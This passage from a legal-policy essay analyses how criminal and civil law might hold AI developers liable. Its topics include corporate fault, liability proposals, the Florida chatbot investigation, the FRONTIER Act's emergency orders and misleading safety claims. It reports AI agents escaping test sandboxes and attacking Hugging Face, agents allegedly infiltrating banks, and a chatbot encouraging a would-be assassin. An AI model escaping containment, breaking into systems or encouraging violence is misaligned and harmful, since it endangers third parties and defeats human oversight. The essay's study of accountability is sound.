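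Criminal liability for carelessness should depend on what the person was careless about. An engineer who leaves a sandbox open has failed to contain an agent, but she has not hacked anyone. Hacking offences generally require intent to enter a computer without permission, so convicting her of hacking would misdescribe what she did and exaggerate her blame. A legislature that wants to punish such carelessness should create an offence of failing to contain a dangerous agent, with a lower maximum sentence than hacking carries. The offence could apply even if no agent escaped, because whether one does is partly luck.

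Prosecutors have started looking at existing law. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies over an "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She did not name the other companies or the banks, and the investigation may not lead to charges.

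### How a company becomes guilty

A company can intend or overlook something only through its people or procedures, so the law needs a rule for when their fault counts as the company's. Under the American rule, which Slabe describes as broad, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of her employment and for the company's benefit. In England, the person at fault must be a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority. This is still wider than the earlier English rule, under which the person had to represent the company's "controlling mind and will".

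If Corvane's engineer recklessly runs the test to help the company launch on time, and the law makes that a crime, an American court can convict Corvane, but an English court can do so only if a senior manager was also at fault. Either rule can produce a result the company doesn't deserve. An American court can convict a company even if its managers did everything they could to stop the engineer, while an English court may have to acquit a company whose managers deliberately avoided hearing bad news. Both rules require a guilty human, so neither applies if an agent causes the harm and no employee was at fault.

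Krook prefers an Australian approach called "systems intentionality", in which a court infers a company's state of mind from its policies, practices and systems. If Corvane had no process for testing its products and no safety standards, a court could find that the company was reckless even if no single employee was. This approach suits the problem of many hands, because a missing procedure may be the fault of the organisation as a whole. However, a court should still ask whether people at Corvane had reason to see that the procedure was missing, because otherwise it would be treating any failure of the system as recklessness.

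A company can deserve punishment if it could have improved its procedures, had good reason to and did not. Slabe instead defends the idea that companies can deserve punishment by arguing that a conviction reaches the people behind the company, namely the shareholders whose capital is at risk and the officers whose reputations suffer. That explains why companies fear convictions, but it does little to show that convictions are deserved, since most shareholders have never heard of the sandbox. The shareholders' losses are a side effect of punishing the company, as a family's loss of income is when a parent goes to prison, and a legislature should count them as a cost.

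American law can also punish senior officers for violations by their subordinates. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a drug company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain that kept food in a rat-infested warehouse. Slabe explains that such officers can be convicted even if they neither committed the violation nor knew about it, but they have a defence if they were powerless to prevent it.

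The cases are closer to negligence than they first appear. The authorities had written to Park about the rats, and he had the power to get rid of them. His fine was only $250. A similar offence for the executive in charge of testing agents might be consistent with punishing people only as they deserve, if the penalty were equally modest and she really had the authority to stop a test. It would be unjust to imprison her on the same basis, or to convict a head of safety whose warnings the chief executive had overruled.

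### Three proposals for AI companies

Mihailis Diamantis, whose work Slabe summarises, proposes fixing the American rule by extending it to AI. If a firm controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, courts would treat the system's conduct as the firm's, much as they do an employee's. Since an AI has no guilty mind, courts would infer the firm's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

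Slabe objects that the rule would ignore how good the company's safeguards were, that the necessary pattern may be hard to prove, and that prosecutors would have to fit an AI's behaviour into crimes written for humans. The first objection matters most to whether punishment is deserved, because a careful company could be as guilty as a careless one under the rule. A pattern can be good evidence of fault, though. If a company's agents broke into other people's computers every month and it changed nothing, it would be fair to infer that the company accepted this. One attack would not support that inference. The proposal might also fail to cover the Hugging Face attack for another reason. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, and it is hard to see how the attack benefited the company, unless "benefit" includes the value of running the test.

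Slabe's own proposal is a failure-to-prevent offence. His model is a British law of 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. For AI, the prosecution would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute.
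2. The defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm. Slabe calls this a negligence offence in substance, with the burden of proof reversed. The company answers for its own safeguards, which fits what it deserves better than treating it as a hacker does.

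The details of Slabe's proposal have problems. Unlike the British offence, which depends on a human committing fraud, Slabe's requires no underlying crime. Taken literally, it could apply to a trading agent that ruins a competitor by lawful means, so the statute would have to limit "harm" to harms that wrong somebody. The threshold could also exclude his main example, however careless OpenAI had been, because he says the damage at Hugging Face was contained.

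The third problem is deciding what counts as reasonable. Slabe writes that a responsible developer would have "little to worry about", but that is true only if developers can tell in advance which precautions a court will accept. Krook points to the English civil rule that professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, provided the practice withstands logical scrutiny. That condition would matter a great deal in AI. If the five largest developers all left their agents unsupervised at night, a court should not treat that as reasonable just because it was common.

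Reversing the burden of proof also weakens the presumption of innocence. Suppose that after hearing all the evidence, a court thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Corvane's precautions were reasonable. In an ordinary trial for negligence it must acquit, because 40 per cent is far more than a reasonable doubt. Under Slabe's offence it must convict, because Corvane has not shown that its precautions were probably reasonable. If the court's estimates were accurate, about 40 of every 100 companies convicted on such evidence would be innocent.

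Slabe defends the reversal on the ground that the company has the evidence. It has the logs and knows which warnings its staff received, whereas a prosecutor may not even know what to ask for. This is a serious reason, though stronger for a company that faces a fine than for a person who faces prison. But a milder rule could require the company only to produce some evidence of reasonable precautions, after which the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were inadequate. A company that kept no records would still lose, but one whose case was evenly balanced would be acquitted. This rule would probably produce fewer convictions, which is acceptable because Slabe says the purpose is to change industry practice, not to increase prosecutions.

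Krook proposes strict liability for developers whose agents create systemic risks, which he defines as large-scale harms to whole societies, economies or infrastructures. He compares such developers to a chemical company that is liable for polluting a river whether or not it was careless. He is not entirely consistent, because he also says developers could be responsible for failing to put proper safeguards in place, which is closer to negligence. He concedes that people still find ways around safeguards despite more than twenty years of research, and that developers may already be trying to prevent this.

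| Proposal | What the prosecution must prove | Could a careful company be guilty? | Who must prove whether it was careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamantis | Harmful conduct by an AI that the firm controls and benefits from, and a state of mind inferred from patterns | Yes | Nobody |
| Slabe | Serious harm caused by a system that the company developed and deployed | Only if it cannot prove its care | The company |
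| Strict liability for systemic risk | A systemic risk that the developer's agents created | Yes | Nobody |

Strict liability formally preserves the presumption of innocence, because the prosecution still has to prove every element of the offence. It does so by removing the element that would show whether the company deserved blame. Anyone who objects to Slabe's reversed burden should therefore object more strongly to Krook's proposal, under which Corvane could prove beyond all doubt that it had been careful and still be guilty. Strict liability is also least suitable for the harms Krook has in mind. It is tolerable when the penalty and stigma are small, but a conviction for endangering a whole society would carry enormous stigma.

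Of the three, Slabe's offence comes closest to punishing only companies that deserve it, especially with the milder rule on proof. It would also deal sensibly with the gang's attack on the hospital, because Corvane's model materially assisted the attack and Corvane could hardly claim due diligence after skipping the required test. Diamantis's rule is less helpful in that case because Corvane did not control what the gang did with the model, and a single ransomed hospital is too small a harm for Krook's offence.

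### The Florida State University shooting

Florida is testing whether a company can be criminally responsible for a crime committed by a user of its chatbot. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six others at Florida State University. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read messages between ChatGPT and the accused, student Phoenix Ikner. Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026) reports that Ikner had asked about ammunition, a gun's power at close range and when the student union was busiest. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* reports that the records also include questions about suicide and how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

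Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as if they had committed it. "If ChatGPT were a person," Uthmeier said, "it would be facing charges for murder." That is doubtful even for a person, because the law on accomplices usually requires more than giving useful help. In England, as Krook explains, an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime and know the facts that make it one. A librarian would not be guilty of murder just for telling a stranger when the student union is busiest, but she might be an accomplice if she had heard all of Ikner's questions, understood what he was planning and decided to help him.

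Encouragement can be easier to condemn than information. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out in 2021 to kill the Queen with a crossbow. When he told a chatbot on the Replika app his plan, it replied, "That's very wise." The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement contributed to the crime but did not consider whether the company behind it was liable. A human friend who said the same thing, knowing that he was serious, could well have been guilty of a crime.

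OpenAI's position differs from that of both the librarian and the friend. The company says it identified an account believed to be Ikner's after learning of the shooting, and then gave the information to the police. If no employee knew of his plan beforehand, it is hard to see how OpenAI could have intended to help him. It may have known that some users would ask for help with violence, but anyone who sells maps or telephones may likewise know that some customers will use them for violence. In tests that Krook cites, researchers posed as would-be attackers, and eight of ten chatbots helped them in more than half of their responses. Those tests came after the shooting, so they cannot show what OpenAI knew at the time, but a developer that ignored them now would have less of an excuse.

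Prosecutors may find better evidence in OpenAI's internal records. They have demanded its policies and training materials on threats of harm, which could show that staff knew of a specific weakness and did not fix it. That might show recklessness about safety, but it would not be enough for a murder charge, and a murder conviction would blame the company for far more than it did.

The investigation has continued alongside a civil suit that Florida filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. On 28 September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. In separate civil cases over the shooting, OpenAI has argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For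 'Third Party' Crime*). There were no reports of criminal charges against the company by late 2026. Ikner's lawyers had by then asked for the evidence from the criminal investigation, and his trial was due to begin on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*.

Uthmeier may himself doubt that existing law is enough, since in September he proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots play a part in crimes. Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, reports that he wants companies to answer for how their technology is "designed, controlled and used". Companies decide how to design and control a chatbot, so they can deserve punishment for doing it recklessly, but they have much less say over how people use it. If an offence made OpenAI guilty whenever a murderer had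 found ChatGPT helpful, the company would be strictly liable for someone else's crime.

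## Whether a crime is needed and would work

An offence may be unnecessary even if it targets a real danger, covers only wrongful conduct and requires recklessness. If a fine or an inspection would make Corvane run its test, also threatening its executives with prison would achieve little. Under the principle of last resort, which European lawyers often call *ultima ratio*, a legislature may criminalise conduct only if milder measures are not enough.

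### Three steps for a legislature

Husak's three external constraints give a procedure for applying this principle. The legislature first names the interest the offence would serve. "Keeping AI safe" is too vague, because almost any rule serves it a little. "Preventing serious cyberattacks that frontier models make easier" is specific enough to check later whether the offence helped.

The legislature then needs evidence that the offence would advance that interest. The bill's sponsors need reasons to think it would lead executives to run more tests. Whether it would depends on how likely executives think they are to be caught and how much they gain by skipping a test.

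Finally, the legislature compares the offence with milder measures. Suppose that developers would skip the test in 20 of every 100 launches with no penalty, 4 with heavy fines, and 3 with the threat of prison. Husak asks whether an equally effective alternative exists. The fine is slightly less effective, so the offence meets this condition. But one extra test in 100 launches may not be worth the investigations, trials and prison terms it would require. Green complained that Husak's list leaves out such burdens, and the comparison makes more sense if the legislature counts them.

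The principle does not require a legislature to try fines first and wait for them to fail. Waiting would be reckless if that failure could kill many people. Lawmakers can reason from experience in other industries, but they need to show more than that fines might not work.

Whether a criminal or a regulatory penalty is milder can depend on who bears it. Park, the supermarket president, paid a criminal fine of $250, while a regulator can fine a large AI company more than a billion dollars without a criminal conviction. Most shareholders would prefer Park's penalty, but an executive would probably prefer the regulator's, because the company pays it and she keeps a clean record.

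### Wrongs that deserve condemnation

Even if heavy fines deterred assault as well as prosecution does, many people would object to a state that only fined violent offenders, because it would fail to tell victims and the public how seriously the victims had been wronged. Legal moralists conclude that criminal law should be the first resort for some wrongs. On their view, an executive who sells a model to a gang, knowing that the gang will use it against hospitals, deserves a conviction even if the threat of a fine would have stopped her.

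This is a good objection, but it could make the principle of last resort useless. A conviction condemns more strongly than any fine, so if condemnation is one of the state's aims, no milder measure would achieve it equally well, and every offence would pass the third step.

A legislature can avoid this by counting condemnation only where the conduct seriously deserved it before the law was passed. The executive who sells to the gang meets that condition. A developer who files a report late does not, and neither does one whose conduct is wrong only because a new law changed what its rivals do. Offences of that kind can be justified only by what they prevent, so they are not needed if a fine would prevent it just as well. Skipping a safety test falls somewhere between these cases, depending on what the executive knew about the danger.

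### The civil penalties that already exist

Three American states have passed comprehensive laws on frontier models, and all three rely on civil penalties. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois's SB 315 has the same limits as New York's act, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), and is the first state law to require annual audits by independent third parties. The audits begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under California's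 and Illinois's acts, and that Illinois's and New York's acts expressly bar private lawsuits.

The European Union's AI Act ties fines to a company's size. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 99, the limit for other breaches is 7 per cent or €35 million for practices that the Act bans, 3 per cent or €15 million for most other duties, and 1 per cent or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect information.

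Two bills in the US Congress would impose daily penalties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches, and $10 million for breaking an emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That bill followed OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered the attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing.

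| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Highest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | In force | 7% of turnover or €35 million |
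| FRONTIER Act | Bill | $1 million a day, or $10 million under an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | $2 million a day, or $20 million under an emergency order |

Suppose Corvane takes in $50 billion a year, about as much as today's leading developers. A fine of $1 million is 0.002 per cent of that, or about ten minutes' revenue. A fine of 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue, and the highest fine in the table, at 7 per cent, is $3.5 billion.

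Now suppose skipping the two-day test lets Corvane launch a model two days early, and the model brings in $5 billion a year. The extra two days are worth about $27 million. If a court counts the skipped test as one violation, a $1 million fine would not deter Corvane even if detection were certain. A $1.5 billion fine would outweigh the gain if Corvane thought its chance of paying it was more than about 2 per cent (27 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 0.018).

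The American state penalties are therefore too small to deter a company motivated only by money, but the obvious remedy is a larger fine. If a legislature caps fines at ten minutes of a company's revenue and they fail to deter, it should try larger fines before turning to prison as a last resort.

### How the FRONTIER Act uses criminal law

The FRONTIER Act shows what a criminal offence might look like at the end of a series of milder measures. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below:

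- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They must publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit, and register with the government.
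- **Very large frontier developers** have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also hire a government-licensed organisation to assess continually whether their safeguards are adequate.

None of these duties carries a criminal penalty. A large developer would pay $10,000 for each day it operates without registering, and even knowingly false statements in a required report would lead only to civil penalties.

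The bill would create one crime: wilfully breaking an emergency order, or wilfully directing someone else to break one. The penalty would be up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. The Secretary of Commerce could use these orders to suspend work on a model, including its use inside the company, if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means roughly a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding.

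This design avoids several problems with AI offences. The order has to describe the danger and what the company must stop doing, so the executive does not have to guess what the law requires. If she carries on, she does so knowingly, which settles most questions of fault. The offence could also deter an executive whom the civil penalty would not. If Corvane ignored a provisional order and then a final one for their full 135 days, a single continuing violation could cost it $1.35 billion, or 2.7 per cent of its annual revenue. An executive might pay that if she believed she was about to win a race worth far more, but she would find ten years in prison harder to accept.

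The weak point is the treatment of mistaken orders. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and in an extreme emergency could do so without first hearing the company. Until a final order replaced it, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. A defendant in an enforcement case could not challenge the validity of a final order either. A person could therefore go to prison for breaking an order that should never have been issued. When many lives may be at stake, there is good reason to make people obey first and argue later, and someone who defies such an order risks other people's safety on her own judgement. But if a court later finds that the order had no reasonable basis, her sentence should at least be reduced.

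The details may change. In a new summary published on 19 November, Trahan said stronger state laws would survive, but the revised text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Damages and the company that cannot pay

Lawsuits are another alternative, and in principle they can reach much larger sums than the state fines. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for harms from advanced AI, and punitive damages for accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose the failure that cost the hospital $8 million also had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected cost of $100 million. Under Weil's proposal, a court could add that $100 million to the hospital's damages, so that Corvane would pay for the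 risk while it still had money.

Without the addition, Corvane has little reason to worry about the disaster. If the company is worth $500 billion, it cannot pay more than that, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruin costs it an expected $5 million, not $100 million. Other people bear 95 per cent of the risk. In a disaster that destroyed the courts or killed the victims' families too, nobody would collect damages.

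Weil's solution depends on a probability that a court would struggle to estimate. If the chance was 1 in 10 million, the extra damages should be $1 million, not $100 million. The US Supreme Court has also said that the Constitution permits few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation, and $100 million is more than twelve times the hospital's loss.

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School prefers negligence to strict liability because it takes more account of a model's benefits to people other than the developer. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes making negligence easier to prove when a model behaves much as a human criminal would. A victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. But he thinks liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since what they find can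 become evidence against them. He concludes that government or independent experts need to check developers' work before harm occurs.

Both problems are reasons for prevention. If nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards, the law has to make it less likely, through required tests, inspections, compulsory insurance or orders to stop. Neither problem shows that these rules must be criminal. A bankrupt company can't pay a criminal fine any more than it can pay damages. When a company breaks a preventive rule, the catastrophe usually hasn't happened yet, so the company can still pay a civil fine. Corvane, for example, could easily have paid $1.5 billion on the day it released its model untested.

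The economic account of punishment implies that prison may still be needed when a company cannot pay or the executive responsible will have left before the penalty is due. Legislators can address some of these cases by taking back bonuses or banning people from running AI companies. If those measures would not work either, the case for prison is much stronger.

### What is known about deterring companies

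*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Sally Simpson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research on how laws, punishments and regulatory measures such as inspections affect offending by companies and their managers, combining the results statistically where possible. New laws and punitive sanctions did not consistently deter offending when used alone. The review found better evidence for combinations of measures and concluded that a mixture would probably work best.

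These findings do not show that punishment fails. Most of the studies were not experiments, and regulators tend to punish the companies that behave worst. Those companies may still break more rules than others even if punishment improved their behavior. Studies in which regulators visit randomly chosen companies avoid this problem.

California's workplace safety agency chose some companies in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar companies that the agency could have chosen but did not. Inspected companies had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries afterwards, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 18 per cent, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26 per cent.

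Publicity can deter companies too. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied a federal policy of issuing a press release whenever a workplace safety penalty exceeded a set amount. Workplaces just above and just below the cut-off were probably much alike, so he could compare what happened around each. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections for the same improvement. This bears on the argument about condemnation because the agency changed behaviour through public disgrace without convicting anyone, though on Husak's definition deliberate disgrace is already a punishment.

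Neither study compares a criminal offence with a civil penalty for the same conduct. Raymond Paternoster and Simpson came a little closer in *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), where they asked business students and managers how likely they would be to commit corporate crimes described in short scenarios. Threats of punishment made little difference to people who thought the act seriously wrong, but did deter those with weaker moral objections. If AI executives are similar, a criminal offence would mainly influence the least scrupulous of them, who may also be the most dangerous. But answers about imaginary crimes are weak evidence of what people would do before a real launch.

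All this evidence comes from industries unlike frontier AI. There are thousands of factories but only a handful of leading AI developers, and regulators cannot measure a fall in catastrophes that have never happened. They could measure whether developers run their tests. The research gives legislators more reason to pay for inspectors than to lengthen sentences. Inspectors would be needed even if sentences were lengthened, because a breach must be found before it can be prosecuted.

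Making a breach criminal can also reduce the chance of any penalty, because the standard of proof is higher. Suppose ten companies each skip a test, and a regulator could prove eight of the breaches on the civil standard, but a prosecutor could prove only three beyond reasonable doubt. If the legislature replaced the fine with a crime, five companies that would have been fined would go unpunished. An offence should therefore usually add to a civil penalty for the same breach, not replace it.

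### The costs of making it a crime

Criminal penalties may harm safety most by discouraging people from investigating and disclosing failures. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins after reviewing its own tests, and a company that feared prosecution might not have done that review. Ramakrishnan sees this danger in ordinary lawsuits, and the threat of prison makes it worse. American companies cannot withhold records on the ground that the records would incriminate them, but their employees can refuse to testify against themselves. Engineers who know why an agent escaped might then stop talking when other developers need to hear from them.

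Aviation has a partial solution. American regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach. A legislature could likewise protect AI staff who promptly report an accident, while still punishing anyone who caused it deliberately. The protection would have to cover criminal prosecution as well as regulatory penalties, or lawyers would advise their clients to say nothing.

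Companies may also threaten to leave. That threat is weaker if the law applies to all models sold in a country, wherever they were trained, because a developer that moved abroad could escape the law only by giving up its customers there. People can leave more easily than companies, and a talented engineer might choose a country where a mistake could not send her to prison. There is little evidence on whether either would leave. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, that inconsistent state rules could drive some services out of some states. Schruers represents the companies concerned, and he was talking about regulation in general, not criminal law.

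Selective prosecution is a greater danger in an industry with so few companies. If four of five developers break a broad rule and the government charges only the one whose chief executive has criticised the government, the charge may be legally sound and still be an abuse of power. Civil regulators can abuse their discretion too, but they cannot send anyone to prison. Attorneys general in Florida and Arizona have already opened criminal investigations into AI companies, and many American attorneys general are elected, so they have something to gain from prosecuting a famous defendant. Clear rules give prosecutors less discretion over whom to charge.

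Small and academic developers may stop doing useful work. The FRONTIER Act has no minimum revenue for its lowest tier, and it counts the computation used in original training together with that used in any later modification. A university team that adapts a freely available frontier model could reasonably wonder whether it is now a "frontier developer". Corvane can pay lawyers to answer that question, but the university might drop the project instead. Fines can be scaled to an organisation's revenue, but a year in prison is as harsh for a professor as for the head of a $50 billion company. A legislature can protect such people by reserving prison for those who knowingly defy an order, because misreading a definition would not be enough to commit that offence.

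## Misleading claims about safety

Corvane's next product is an assistant that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. Before the launch, Corvane pays 40 volunteers to try to trick the assistant into showing them records they have no right to see, and 12 succeed. An executive then tells hospitals and a regulator that nobody succeeded, to win sales and official approval. The case for punishing her is about as strong as any in AI development. The lie would be wrong even if no law mentioned AI, it puts patients' privacy at risk, and she knows what she is doing. In most countries the lie is already a crime, either as fraud or as a false statement to the government.

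### The elements of fraud and false statements

The elements vary between offences and countries, but most of them come from a short list:

1. Falsity: the statement is untrue or misleading.
2. Materiality: it could influence the decision of the person who hears it.
3. Knowledge or intent: the speaker knows that it is false and usually means to deceive.
4. Reliance: somebody believes it and acts on it.
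5. Loss: somebody is worse off as a result.

People who sue for fraud normally have to prove all five elements, but prosecutors often need only the first three. Under American federal law, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, even if no official believed it. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the federal mail, wire and bank fraud statutes require materiality but not reliance or loss. Leaving out reliance and loss makes sense if the aim is to punish people for creating a danger. The executive is no less to blame if a suspicious inspector repeats the test and discovers the truth.

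The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI includes a civil claim of fraudulent misrepresentation that covers all five elements. It quotes the company's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and alleges that this was untrue, that safety matters to people choosing a chatbot, that they relied on the claim, and that minors came to harm. To cover knowledge, it alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. A company that only should have known was negligent, which is not normally enough to prove criminal fraud. The word "willful" can also mislead, because Florida's consumer protection law applies it to businesses that should have known their conduct was deceptive.

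### California's two bills

California's SB 53 forbids more than fraud law does, but its penalties are only civil. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators amended the bill to add this exemption and cut the maximum penalty to a tenth of the original figure.

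The exemption requires both good faith and reasonableness, so a company that sincerely repeats a claim it should have checked can still break the law. That is acceptable for a civil penalty. A criminal offence should require that the speaker knew the claim was false or misleading, because under the same wording courts could convict people who believed what they said.

SB 53's ban applies to every frontier developer, but only the large ones face the penalty. The ban covers only catastrophic risks, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act, so Corvane's lie about patient records would probably fall outside it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also criticizes the law for not requiring anyone to verify that companies keep their commitments, and for setting no standard for how good the commitments must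 be. Without such a standard, a company could promise very little and truthfully report that it had kept its promise.

The April 2024 version of an earlier California bill, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required a senior officer at many developers, ranked chief technology officer or higher, to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the developer was complying with the bill. Perjury requires a statement that the person knows to be false, but California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the person does not know to be true in the same way. An officer who signed without checking could therefore have been at risk of prosecution, while one who checked carefully and made an honest mistake should have been safe. This standard is reasonable if the certificate says that certain tests took place. It would be harsher if the officer had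 to swear that the tests were good enough, because experts can disagree about that.

In August 2024 the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury provision after industry objected. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the amended bill imposed only civil penalties for false statements to authorities. Nathan Calvin, who was campaigning for the bill, wrote that it created no new criminal liability. But his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the new, unsworn statements of compliance would still come under existing law on giving false documents to a public agency. The amendment may therefore have mattered less than it seemed, since an officer who deliberately lied to the state could still have committed a crime. The governor vetoed the bill the following month.

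SB 53 may leave a gap that SB 1047 did not. It requires developers to publish their safety reports on their own websites, and a law against lying to officials may not cover a report that isn't submitted to one. A legislature could close this gap by making it an offence to knowingly make a materially false statement in a legally required safety report, wherever the company publishes it.

### Charges and lawsuits so far

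In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). He allegedly raised more than $40 million by claiming that the company's own AI powered the app (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). According to prosecutors, workers overseas were processing the purchases by hand. Saniger pleaded not guilty (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025), and no verdict had been reported by early December 2026.

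The case fits easily into fraud law because a court can find out whether software or people placed the orders, and investors put in money based on what they were told about this. But it concerns what a product could do, not whether it was safe. The main disputes about safety claims are civil, and they show that such claims are much harder to prove false.

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability,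 but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Even if OpenAI read its framework wrongly, a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody there knew the reading was wrong, and ambiguous wording makes this difficult. The Midas Project fairly replies that OpenAI wrote the framework and should have clarified it before the release. Although this does not show that anybody lied, it is a good argument for a civil penalty, because otherwise companies would gain by writing vague commitments.

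Several states have since sued OpenAI for misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Florida sued in June 2026, and Texas has filed a similar suit, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI says it has added protections for younger users and will keep improving them. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI is about the university shooting, not the company's safety claims.

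California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations.

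An assurance of constant oversight is easier to check than a claim that a chatbot is safe, because the company either had people or software watching the tests or it did not. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as alleging that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". If true, this may show recklessness about the tests, but a fraud prosecutor would need evidence that the people who promised oversight knew there was none.

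### Five statements by one company

Suppose Corvane publishes one of the following statements on its website, where hospitals read it before deciding whether to buy the assistant. Each row is a separate case.

| Corvane's statement | The facts |
|---|---|
| "None of our 40 volunteers obtained a record." | Twelve did. |
| "In our latest test, none of our 40 volunteers obtained a record." | This is true, but some volunteers succeeded in each of the four earlier tests. |
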